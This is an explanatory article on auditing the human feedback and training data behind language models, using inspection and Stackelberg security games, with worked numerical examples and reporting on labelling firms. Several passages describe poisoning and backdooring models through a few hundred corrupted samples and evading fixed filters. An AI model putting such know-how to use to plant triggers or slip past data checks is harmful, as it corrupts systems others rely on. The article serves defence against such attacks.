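# Auditing AI training data and human feedback when providers respond strategically

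## How training data and human feedback are gathered and checked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and judgments that people supply. A model's developer takes in far more of this material than it can examine. The providers include paid annotators, labelling firms, ordinary users and the authors of web pages. Some cut corners, some push their own views, and a few may plant harmful examples. Providers also adjust to the checks they expect.

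Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a large literature on inspectors with too little time to check everything, such as airport police or benefit offices. Researchers have only recently begun to apply that work to AI training data.

### From web page to model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. People wrote that text for their own reasons, such as gaining readers, advertising income or reputation, and most never deal with the developer. Anyone who can publish a page or edit Wikipedia is therefore a possible provider, and the developer cannot withhold pay from them.

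A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

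That further training uses two kinds of human data. The first is written demonstrations, which pair a prompt with an ideal answer for the model to imitate. Professionals now write many of these. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature in The Verge describes contractors who write prompts, ideal answers ("golden outputs"), step-by-step reasoning for the model to follow, and checklists of what a good answer must contain ("rubrics"). On one project, each task took several hours. Rubrics matter for work such as advertising copy or financial analysis, which a computer can't test the way it can test whether code runs.

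The second kind is preference data, a record of which of two answers someone judged better. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing one, which is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls comparisons the more practical and scalable source. Comparisons can come from annotators or from users of a deployed chatbot. They can also come from another language model, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes, though someone still has to choose and instruct that model.

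Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write each record as a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label Z for the winner. Developers use these records in two ways. They can train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score r(x, y), usually on the assumption that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Alternatively, the developer can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation. A bad label does damage with either method, but with a reward model it can also affect the scores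 of answers that no human ever saw.

Providers' pay varies widely. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some at hundreds of dollars an hour. Dzieza reports that about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos through Mercor for $21 an hour, until the firm closed the project and offered them the same work at $16. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job-board count from late 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Workers who spend weeks waiting for tasks earn a good deal less than the advertised rates. Users who click on the better of two answers are generally not paid.

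### What an audit is, and what it costs

An audit has four steps. The developer, or a firm working for it, selects an item, a batch or a provider. Someone inspects the selection and judges whether it is acceptable. Then the developer acts on the verdict by removing the data, relabeling it, withholding pay or ending the contract. The last step matters because a check without consequences gives a provider no reason to behave differently.

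The effectiveness of an audit depends on the audit rate and detection accuracy. The audit rate is the probability that the developer selects a given item, batch or provider for inspection. Detection accuracy is the probability that the inspector recognises bad data when inspecting it. For individual items, multiplying the two gives the share of bad items caught, so a developer that audits 10% of items at random with 60% accuracy catches 6% of the bad ones.

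Having experts check every item in a large dataset is expensive. Suppose a developer buys one million comparisons, and each takes an annotator three minutes at $20 an hour. Each comparison then costs $1, and the whole set costs $1 million. If a specialist also needs three minutes per comparison and earns $90 an hour, the median advertised rate for maths and science roles on the AITraining.jobs card, each check costs $4.50. Checking the whole set would cost $4.5 million. A budget of $100,000 pays for about 22,000 checks, or 2.2% of the set. In general, the share a developer can audit is B/(cN), where B is the budget, c the cost of one check and N the number of items. The three minutes are an invented figure, but a full expert check would be expensive at any plausible value.

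Reviewing every item is more practical for long tasks. If a contractor spends four hours on a demonstration and a reviewer needs half an hour to assess it, reviewing every demonstration may be affordable. Reading all the web text used for pretraining is not feasible. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words, and pretraining sets contain trillions.

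### How labelling firms check their workers

Reporting from 2025 and 2026 describes checks on paid providers that begin before they start work. Mercor interviews applicants through an AI system and, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story, asks a small percentage of them to share their screens. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the firm claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants.

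Once hired, Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software. Dzieza describes a program called Insightful that logged one contractor's activity to the second and pinged him if he stopped typing for a few minutes. The firm could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Other workers review the finished tasks, and others grade the rubrics. The developer also checks the data in batches, often pausing a project until it has seen how the new data affects the model.

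The penalties are severe and often unexplained. Workers on Surge AI's platform may learn they have been dismissed only when they log in and find no tasks. Bianet interviewed a contractor whose client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer.

Much of this checking doesn't measure the quality of each annotator's work. Software that records keystrokes can verify that someone was at a desk, but that is little evidence that their answers are good. The batch-level check relies on the finished model's performance, which Liu and colleagues call an aggregate, delayed and noisy guide to any one annotator's effort, so the developer cannot use it to decide whom to stop paying. Expert review can support that decision, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the industry's usual method, but it works less well for comparisons on which careful people disagree.

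Workers also adapt. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Journal that the firm had caught some contractors using AI to do their critiques. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, saw her target time fall from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracker and asked chatbots for help with her prompt. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. A second contractor worked unpaid with the clock off so that his recorded times looked acceptable, which made the firm's data on how long tasks take inaccurate. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms, so his account shows that such evasion happens but not how common it is.

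### Three motives

The retail expert wanted to save effort, which is probably the most common reason for bad data and requires no ill will. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of poor annotation. In their model, an annotator either treats a comparison carefully, so that the label follows the true preference probability, or flips a coin without caring which answer wins. Anything that makes careful work easier or penalizes careless work should help.

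An annotator may instead want to steer the model towards a particular opinion. Someone who thinks chatbots are too cautious about politics might mark every cautious answer as the worse one, even those they thought were fine. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hao and Duan in which annotators misreport their preferences to pull the developer's overall result towards their own interests. These labels take effort and lean in one direction. They are also hard to tell from sincere disagreement, because the developer asked for opinions.

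The third motive is poisoning, which means planting harmful behaviour in the model. The provider might want the model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears (a "backdoor"), or to give dangerous answers more generally. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a few hundred samples, or a fraction of a percent of the feedback, were enough to poison a model. A poisoner may care little about losing pay.

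A random check is much more likely to expose a lazy annotator than one who corrupts only a few labels. Suppose each task has two possible answers, one of them clearly right. An annotator who flips a coin on 30% of the tasks gets about 15% wrong, and a random check of 20 labels has a 96% chance of including at least one error. If another annotator corrupts five labels out of 1,000 and does the rest perfectly, the same check has about a 10% chance of including any of the five, and the inspector would still have to recognise it as wrong.

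### Why a fixed filter invites evasion

Developers already screen data automatically by blocking certain web domains, searching for keywords, and running classifiers, which are models trained to recognise undesirable text. Kim and colleagues object that such filters treat poisoning as a static sorting problem and may encourage an adaptive adversary to craft inputs that fall just below the threshold. Checks on paid annotation have the same weakness. An annotator who learns that a firm flags every comparison finished in under 30 seconds can wait 31, and one who learns that it always rechecks a newcomer's first 50 tasks can work carefully on only those. A filter still stops providers who don't know about it or won't make the effort to evade it, but its hit rate on last year's data is weak evidence of how well it will work against people who have since studied it.

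In game theory terms, the *players* are the developer and the provider. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. A *strategy* is a plan of action, either fixed ("pure") or chosen at random from fixed plans with set probabilities ("mixed"). A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy.

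Suppose a provider can corrupt one of two batches and the developer can audit only one. Corrupting batch A gains the provider 2 and corrupting batch B gains it 1, but the provider gains nothing if the developer audits the corrupted batch. The developer loses whatever the provider gains. If the developer always audits A, the provider does best by corrupting B and gains 1. If the developer chooses by tossing a fair coin, the provider does best by corrupting A, which gains 2 half the time, for an average of 1. But if the developer audits A with probability two-thirds, corrupting A gains an average of 2 × 1/3 and corrupting B gains an average of 1 × 2/3, so the provider averages 2/3 either way. Any other probability would let the provider average more.

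An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Here the developer audits A two-thirds of the time and the provider corrupts A one-third of the time. The developer gets more from the same budget by being unpredictable, even if the provider knows the exact odds.

### Feedback auditing as a security game

Kim, Choo, Neoh and Tambe propose treating the auditing of human feedback this way. They start from the Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after learning it. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources commits to a randomised plan for protecting a set of targets, and an attacker observes the plan and picks one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is protected and one for each side if it is not. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the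 US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to schedule patrols.

In the proposed version, the attacker is a strategic annotator who chooses which data to corrupt to push the model as far as possible from the developer's written principles. The defender is the developer, which commits to an auditing policy in advance. In a longer preprint of the paper, Kim and colleagues observe that the attacker has to act first, since the corrupted data must arrive before anyone can inspect it. The developer can still commit beforehand to a rule for choosing what to inspect, then carry out the inspections later. Kim and colleagues suggest that an audit might discard or relabel suspect items, compare annotators with one another, and concentrate on the data that most influences the model. Weaker language models could do some of the auditing, but they might miss subtle manipulation.

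Real annotators will not see the whole audit policy. Kim and colleagues reply that annotators can often learn parts of it, such as whose work tends to get rechecked, and that a policy robust to partial leakage will probably hold up in milder conditions. Their argument seems right for catching bad data. It is less convincing for deterrence, which means making misconduct so unprofitable that nobody tries it, because providers cannot be deterred by an audit rate they do not know about.

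The paper is a position paper from the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. It contains no experiment and no algorithm for auditing feedback. The use of these games at airports is evidence that organisations can apply them in practice, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can supply the numbers the games would need for training data.

Estimating the payoffs looks like the hardest of the difficulties that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The developer would need to know how much damage each corrupted item would do to the finished model, which is a causal question. They suggest influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if a given training example had more or less weight. Those estimates would have to remain reliable despite noisy labels, collusion and drift. Annotators who coordinate their false answers will look reassuringly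 consistent, and figures worked out for one month's data may not fit the next month's.

The standard game also assumes that the attacker attacks a single target and that the payoffs depend only on that target and whether the defender protected it. But poisoned examples can work together, so the harm from one may depend on how many others got through. The paper does not list this problem. A developer could perhaps define a target as a provider or a whole batch instead of a single label, but the paper leaves that choice open.

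Two other difficulties on their list concern the attacker. First, the developer must design its randomised audits knowing that providers will observe some of them, but not knowing how much they will observe. Second, the game assumes a very strong adversary, who studies the policy and picks the most damaging option. That assumption is reasonable for a determined poisoner, but a tired contractor with three and a half hours for an eight-hour task is not trying to maximise harm. A policy built for the poisoner could spend most of its budget on data that this contractor never touches. Kim and colleagues call for work on what the approach can guarantee against weaker and more realistic attackers.

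## Deterring one provider: audit rate, penalty and commitment

A tired contractor is easier to deter than a determined poisoner, because she has pay and future work to lose. Suppose she must decide whether to do a batch of comparisons properly or fake it by clicking at random. Faking saves her effort worth g dollars. If an audit exposes the fake she loses L dollars, counting withheld pay, any bonus and whatever later work was worth to her. With an audit rate of a and a detection accuracy of d, an audit exposes a faked batch with probability a × d. Faking doesn't pay when

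a × d × L ≥ g.

If faking a batch saves a provider $2, exposure costs her $40 and the auditor recognises 80% of the fakes he checks, the audit rate has to be at least 2 / (0.8 × 40) = 6.25%, or one batch in 16, to deter faking. At a rate of 5%, she would expect to lose $1.60 through exposure for every batch she faked, and would still come out 40 cents ahead.

A higher audit rate can make up for a less accurate auditor. An auditor who recognises only 40% of fakes has to check 12.5% of the batches. But if the penalty is very small, even auditing every batch won't deter the annotator, because 0.8 × L must reach $2. The annotator therefore needs at least $2.50 at stake. Someone with a throwaway account and $2 of pending pay has less than that to lose, as does an unpaid chatbot user or the author of a web page, so the developer can only catch and remove their bad data.

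The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from other uses of their time and resources. The condition for deterrence changes slightly when detection also removes the gain. In the arms-control model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state profits from a violation only if the inspector misses it, so the chance of detection must reach g / (g + L). With a gain g of $2 and a loss L of $40, that is 4.8%, compared with 5% in the annotator's case. The annotator's condition suits careless work, because the worker keeps the benefit of the saved effort even if caught. The arms-control condition applies to a poisoner who gains nothing once the developer deletes the data.

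Both versions assume that the provider knows the audit rate and weighs a small chance of a large loss at its average value.

### What happens without commitment

The developer must also want to audit at that rate. Suppose an audit costs $3, and a bad batch that reaches the training set does $30 of harm. The developer and the provider choose at the same time, and neither can make a binding promise.

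| | Annotator works honestly | Annotator fakes the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't audit | Developer: $0. Annotator: $0 | Developer: −$30. Annotator: +$2 |
| Developer audits | Developer: −$3. Annotator: $0 | Developer: −$9. Annotator: −$30 |

The bottom-right figures are averages. The developer pays $3 for the audit and still suffers the $30 of harm one time in five, which adds $6. The annotator saves $2 but, four times in five, loses $40.

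No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the annotator always works honestly, the developer stops auditing, and the annotator then starts faking. If she always fakes, the developer audits every batch, and she goes back to honest work. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The developer audits 6.25% of batches, which leaves the annotator indifferent between working and faking. The annotator fakes 12.5% of batches, which leaves the developer indifferent between auditing and not auditing. This share is 3/24, because an audit costs $3 and prevents 0.8 × $30 = $24 of harm if the batch is bad. The developer's average loss per batch is then 0.125 × $30 = $3.75 without an audit and $3 + 0.125 × $6 = $3.75 with one.

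Game theorists call this an inspection game. The field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. None of these applications involves training data, so applying inspection games to annotators is an inference from them.

In equilibrium, the annotator's faking rate depends only on the developer's costs, and the audit rate depends only on the annotator's stakes. Doubling the penalty to $80 lets the developer cut the audit rate to 3.125%, but the annotator still fakes 12.5% of batches and the developer still loses $3.75 per batch.

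*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for two AI models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, how often the solver behaves well depends on what the auditor gains from a catch and loses from a check or a false alarm, not on the solver's own punishment.

Avenhaus applied the model to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, which gives some evidence of how well such equilibria describe people. In equilibrium, the inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and just enough passengers dodge the fare for the fines to cover the cost of inspection. Munich's inspection rate was roughly what the model recommends, but the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, according to a complaint by the city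 treasurer in 1997. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and get away before the check.

### What commitment is worth

If the developer instead fixes its audit rate in advance at slightly above 6.25%, and keeps to it whatever happens, the annotator loses by faking, so she works honestly. The developer then pays only for the audits, which cost about 19 cents per batch (0.0625 × $3) instead of $3.75.

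It audits at almost the same rate with or without commitment. Without commitment, 19 cents of the $3.75 went on audits and the other $3.56 was harm from undetected fakes. Commitment removes that harm because it gives an annotator who is almost indifferent between honesty and faking a small but definite reason to be honest.

Michael Maschler noticed this effect in 1966, and von Stengel (2014) proves it for a broad class of two-by-two games in *Recursive Inspection Games*. When the inspector commits to the same inspection probability it would use in the simultaneous game, the other side obeys the rules. The inspector does strictly better than in the simultaneous game, and the inspected party is no worse off. The proof requires that the inspector prefers legal behaviour to a violation when inspecting at that rate, as the developer does here.

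A developer usually buys many batches from the same person, which affects when it should check them. In a game by Melvin Dresher, an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them. Von Stengel extended the game to allow repeated violations. Suppose an annotator delivers ten batches and knows that the developer can make only one check, which always catches a fake in the batch checked. If she is caught, the contract ends and she loses 20 times what she would gain from a successful fake. Under von Stengel's formula, the developer checks the first batch with probability 1/30. If the check is still unused, it checks the second with probability 1/29, and so on up to 1/22 for the ninth and 1 for the tenth. The annotator works honestly until the check has been used, then fakes every remaining batch, an average of 1.5 of the ten.

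If the developer instead picked the batch to check with equal probability from all ten, the provider would fake 4.5 batches on average, because the check would more often come early and leave her free to fake afterwards. The developer can also follow the better plan without knowing how many fakes have already got through, since the inspection probabilities don't depend on that number.

### Why the promise is hard to keep

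A successful audit policy looks like a waste of money, because once every annotator works honestly, the developer pays $3 for each audit and finds nothing. The data have already arrived by then, so auditing them cannot change how the annotator behaved. If the developer considers only that batch, an audit is worth its price only when the chance of a fake exceeds 12.5%. A manager looking for savings would cancel the programme, and annotators who foresaw the cut would begin to fake. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same tension between a solver and an auditor, where stronger penalties improve the solver's behaviour and so weaken the auditor's incentive to check it.

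Publishing the rules helps, as long as someone can verify that the developer follows them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lists published audit criteria, mandatory exam proctoring and legally required credential checks as settings where commitment is realistic. Maschler's inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds others can verify. A data contract could similarly state the audit rate and use a public lottery draw to select the batches. At a rate of 6.25%, annotators or their representatives could then expect about 625 audits across 10,000 batches and ask to see the count.

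A developer can also pay an outside auditor in advance for a fixed number of checks, so that skipping a check saves the developer nothing. The contract has to pay for completed checks whether or not they find anything, because an auditor paid only for catches has the same reason as the developer to stop looking once annotators behave. A flat fee also rewards careless checks, so the developer needs to test the auditor too, for instance with a few deliberately faked batches.

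Repeated dealings give the developer a reason of its own to keep its promise to audit. Skipping audits saves it 19 cents a batch, but if annotators notice and the relationship falls back to the game without commitment, it loses an extra $3.56 on every later batch. Skipping is worthwhile only if the deception lasts a long time, which it might. At the promised audit rate of 6.25%, an annotator would have to go 47 batches without an audit before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Annotators who shared their audit histories would find out much sooner.

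Agarwal and colleagues use a different remedy for their AI models. They keep changing the rewards of the solver and auditor during training so that neither gets stuck in bad behaviour. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this cut hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. The method relies on models that adjust gradually over many rounds of training. Human annotators can read a new pay schedule and change their behaviour the same day, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond.

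### More audits or harsher penalties

With commitment in place, the deterrence condition depends only on the product of audit rate, accuracy and penalty. This suggests that the developer can save money by raising the penalty and auditing less. If it raises the penalty from $40 to $400, it can cut the audit rate from 6.25% to 0.625% and its spending from 19 cents to about 2 cents per batch. Economists associate this argument with Becker's essay. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) states the argument's extreme form, in which the best fine under certain circumstances is a person's entire wealth, because that allows the lowest rate of detection.

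Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believed that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity, though none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. If annotators respond the same way, cutting the audit rate tenfold and raising the penalty tenfold would weaken deterrence, even though the product of the two stays the same.

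An annotator can also lose only so much. A labelling firm can withhold pay and end the contract, but it can hardly collect $4,000 from someone who earns $16 an hour. Losing the contract hurts her only to the extent that the job is better than her next-best option. A specialist with steady, well-paid work may have thousands of dollars at stake, while a newcomer waiting for tasks may have almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell find that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most people. A developer has to set the audit rate high enough to deter the providers with the least to lose, and at that rate it has less reason to threaten the others with ruinous penalties.

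Then there are honest annotators whom an auditor wrongly accuses. Suppose an audit condemns 10% of honest batches. Honest work now carries a risk too, so the deterrence condition becomes

a × (d − α) × L ≥ g,

where α is the chance that an audited honest batch fails. With α = 0.1 and a $40 penalty, the required audit rate rises from 6.25% to 7.1%, and an honest annotator loses 29 cents per batch on average. If α were as high as d, auditing would deter nobody, because honest work would be just as likely to bring punishment.

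Raising the penalty from $40 to $400 in this example lowers the audit rate to 0.71% and leaves the honest annotator's average loss at 29 cents. Over 100 batches, her chance of at least one wrongful penalty falls from about 51% to about 7%, but each penalty is ten times as large. Most people would find losing $400 more than ten times as bad as losing $40, especially if they needed the money for rent.

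A more reliable verdict helps more than either policy. Suppose the developer penalises an annotator only if a second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also fails the batch. Detection accuracy falls to 64% and false accusations fall to 1%. With a $40 penalty, the required audit rate is then 7.9%, barely more than before, and the honest annotator's average loss drops from 29 cents to about 3. The second reviewer sees only the batches that failed the first review, so the extra cost is small. Two reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes would achieve less.

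Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (September 2026) analyse this trade-off formally. They model a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants and can verify some of their claims. An applicant can improve, fake a claim or give up. The condition for deterrence has the same form as the annotator's: the probability of detection times the difference between acceptance and exposure must be at least what the applicant gains by faking. In one of their examples, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, with acceptance worth 1 and exposure worth −1. She fakes the statement at a detection probability of 5% and earns the credential at 40%, with the switch at 20%.

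In the paper's model, audits sometimes flag honest applicants, and more auditing produces more of these errors. Accuracy therefore peaks at the lowest audit rate that deters faking, provided that deterrence improves accuracy more than the false flags reduce it. In a simplified version, half the applicants are qualified and the rest can only fake or stay away. Deterrence requires a 40% audit rate, and an audit wrongly flags 10% of the honest people it checks. By the paper's formula, the firm decides 50% of cases correctly with no audits and 98% at the 40% rate, but only 95% if it audits everyone, because audits beyond 40% add false flags without deterring anyone else. Welfare, which also counts the harm to people falsely accused, peaks at the same rate under a similar condition.

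The firm and a social planner, who counts everybody's interests, would reach that level of deterrence in different ways. The firm pays for audits and loses some good applicants to false alarms, so it wants few audits and the harshest penalty allowed. The planner also considers the harm the penalty does to the falsely accused, which rises faster than the penalty, and so chooses milder penalties and more audits. For an applicant who gains 0.85 by faking, putting the values from one of the paper's simulations into its formula gives the planner a penalty of about 4.8 and a detection probability of 18%. The firm chooses the maximum penalty of 8 and a probability of 11%. When faking becomes more tempting, the planner audits more and leaves the penalty unchanged.

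These results are theorems and simulations with invented populations, and they concern applicants, but a labelling firm is in a similar position. It pays for every review, while a mistaken dismissal mostly harms the annotator. The model would predict that such a firm makes unexplained dismissals like those described by workers on Surge AI's platform, though those dismissals could have other causes. A firm that struggled to replace good annotators would lose more from mistaken dismissals and so have more reason to be careful.

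### Whether audit threats change behaviour

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that tested audits and audit threats on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to random subsets of both groups, telling some people that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited. Both the earlier audits and the letters raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, where there was almost no evasion to begin with.

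*Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) reports mixed results from an earlier experiment in Minnesota. The state wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers to say it would closely examine their next returns. People on low and middle incomes then paid more tax than a comparison group, mainly those with the most opportunity to evade. People on high incomes reported sharply less, which the deterrence condition doesn't predict, unless perhaps they expected the examiners to miss a good deal.

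Both experiments support the claim that a credible threat changes what people do when they have room to cheat. They are weaker evidence that a threat works at the low audit rates that make commitment look so cheap. A letter promising an audit, or a 50% chance of one, is a much stronger signal than a contract clause saying that 6.25% of batches will be audited.

The closest parallel to paid annotation is a call-centre study by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. They varied how closely the employer appeared to check telephone fundraisers, who could earn more by claiming pledges that nobody had made. A significant fraction cheated more when checking appeared to fall, as the deterrence condition predicts. Many others didn't respond, and whether employees responded was related to how well they felt the company treated them. If annotators are similar,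 a firm that relies on harsh, unexplained penalties may lead some who would have been honest without audits to cheat.

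## Dividing a limited audit budget among many targets

Most developers buy several kinds of data, and a provider who expects frequent checks on one kind can misbehave on another, so the right audit rate for each kind depends on the rates for the others. Stackelberg security games deal with this problem by assigning each target a coverage, the probability that the developer protects it.

### A worked example with three targets

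Suppose a provider judges safety comparisons, writes coding demonstrations and rates general chat, and will corrupt one of these three tasks. The numbers in this example are invented, and applying the game to annotators is an inference from work on airports and ports.

| Target | Provider's payoff if not audited | Provider's payoff if audited | Developer's loss if not audited | Developer's loss if audited |
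|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons | 10 | −10 | 50 | 0 |
| Coding demonstrations | 6 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| General chat | 2 | −10 | 5 | 0 |

The developer can afford a total coverage of 0.6, or three audits in every five rounds of work. If a target has coverage c and corrupting it gains the provider R, and if a catch removes that gain and costs her L, she expects

(1 − c) × R − c × L = R − c × (R + L).

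Three ways of spending the budget give her these payoffs:

| Coverage of safety, coding and chat | Payoff from safety | Payoff from coding | Payoff from chat | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 6 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 40 |
| 0.6, 0, 0 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.38, 0.22, 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2 | 7.8 |

With equal coverage, the provider corrupts the safety comparisons and expects to gain 6. If the developer spends the whole audit budget on safety, she switches to coding and still expects to gain 6, though the harm is much smaller. The last policy makes safety and coding equally attractive to her and reduces her expected gain to 2.44.

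Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, find such policies with an algorithm named ORIGAMI. It starts with the target that would give the attacker the highest payoff if nothing were protected, and adds coverage there until the payoff falls to that of the next target. It then covers both so that their payoffs fall together, adds the next target when they reach its level, and stops when the budget runs out or a target has full coverage. In the example, the first 0.2 of coverage lowers safety's payoff from 10 to 6, equal to coding's. The remaining 0.4 lowers both to 2.44. Chat's payoff is only 2 even without auditing, so auditing it would achieve nothing unless the total budget were above 0.65.

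ORIGAMI requires that more coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A more general method, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006, solves a separate problem for each target the provider might attack. For coding, the developer chooses the coverages to maximise c₂ subject to

6 − 16c₂ ≥ 10 − 20c₁, 6 − 16c₂ ≥ 2 − 12c₃ and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 0.6,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the coverages of safety, coding and chat. The first two conditions make coding the provider's best choice. Everything here is linear, so a computer can solve it quickly. The answer is a coverage of 0.22 for coding and a loss of 7.8. The same exercise for safety gives a loss of 31.1. For chat there is no solution, because making chat her best choice would take a total coverage of 0.65. The developer compares the results and picks the policy for coding.

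At that policy, the provider is indifferent between coding and safety, and the standard model assumes that she then chooses whichever is better for the developer. The developer can ensure this by moving a very small amount of coverage from coding to safety.

To deter her from corrupting any target, the developer needs coverage of R / (R + L) for each one, as in the arms-control model. That is 0.5 for safety, 0.375 for coding and 0.167 for chat, or 1.04 in total, which is well over the budget. If she lost 30 instead of 10 when caught, a total of 0.48 would be enough.

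These figures assume that an audit always recognises bad data. If audits recognise it only 80% of the time, a coverage of 0.38 requires an audit rate of about 47%. The figures also assume that every audit costs the same. If auditing coding work costs twice as much, the same budget covers only 0.31 of safety and 0.14 of coding, and leaves the provider with 3.71.

Working with coverages also keeps the calculation small. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that 10 patrols can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, while a list of coverages has only 100 numbers, one per target. They prove that, if the patrols are interchangeable, choosing randomly among these assignments with the right probabilities can always produce the chosen coverages.

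### What counts as a target

A developer could treat each comparison as a target, but with a million comparisons it would have to estimate four million payoffs. It could instead group similar comparisons and audit everything in a group at the same rate. Grouping by batch makes sense when the developer accepts or rejects whole batches, as in the earlier examples of deterrence. Grouping by task type, as in the three-target example, requires the fewest estimates, but it hides differences within a type. A provider might exploit this by corrupting only the safety comparisons about one subject.

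Treating providers as targets changes the game more. An outsider choosing which annotator to bribe still fits the security game. But if the annotators themselves are tempted to cheat, each decides for herself, and many may cheat at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) distinguishes its model of many agents from security games on this ground, because the cost of inspection in a security game does not grow with the number of attackers. It also notes that finding the leader's best commitment is computationally hard with as few as two followers.

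### Choosing the penalty as well

In the three-target example, the developer took the penalty as given. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the defender choose it. Its main example is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of n accesses, and it commits to the probability of auditing each one and to a penalty x for anyone it catches. Blocki and colleagues argue that heavy fines make employees fearful and less productive, so their model subtracts an amount proportional to x from the hospital's payoff even if it catches nobody.

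This cost limits how far the developer should replace audits with penalties. With a total coverage of 0.6, a penalty of about 22.5 is just enough to deter the provider from corrupting any of the three targets. A higher penalty would cost the developer more without changing the provider's behavior. If penalties are very expensive, the developer may do better with a lower one that doesn't deter all corruption.

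Adding the penalty makes the calculation much harder. For any fixed penalty, the problem for each target is still linear. When the penalty can vary, each comparison between two targets contains products of coverage and penalty, and the set of acceptable policies is no longer convex, which means a policy halfway between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable. Standard methods can then no longer guarantee the best answer.

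Repeatedly halving the range of penalties can miss the best one, because the defender's payoff may have several peaks as the penalty rises. Trying evenly spaced penalties works if punishing reduces the defender's payoff only slightly. But if each unit of penalty reduces it greatly, a small error in the penalty causes a large error in the payoff, so the spacing has to be impractically fine.

At the best policy, each target either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the attacker as the attacked one. This holds in the three-target example, and the algorithm in *Audit Games* relies on it. The algorithm sorts the targets by how much the attacker gains from each when the defender doesn't audit, then tries each possible cut-off. Targets below the cut-off get no audits, and those above it are audited so that they are all equally attractive.

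For a given cut-off, the penalty determines all the coverages, because they must equalise the attacker's payoffs and add up to the audit budget. The defender's payoff is then a ratio of two polynomials in the penalty. The algorithm finds the penalties where the derivative of this ratio is zero, checks the ends of the allowed range, and keeps the best policy over all cut-offs and attacked targets.

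Blocki and colleagues prove that this method can get as close to the best policy as the user wants, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The bound for each target the attacker might choose grows with the fifth power of the number of targets, so doubling the targets could multiply the time by 32 or more. The method would suit a few dozen task types better than a million comparisons.

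### Reviewers who can check only some of the work

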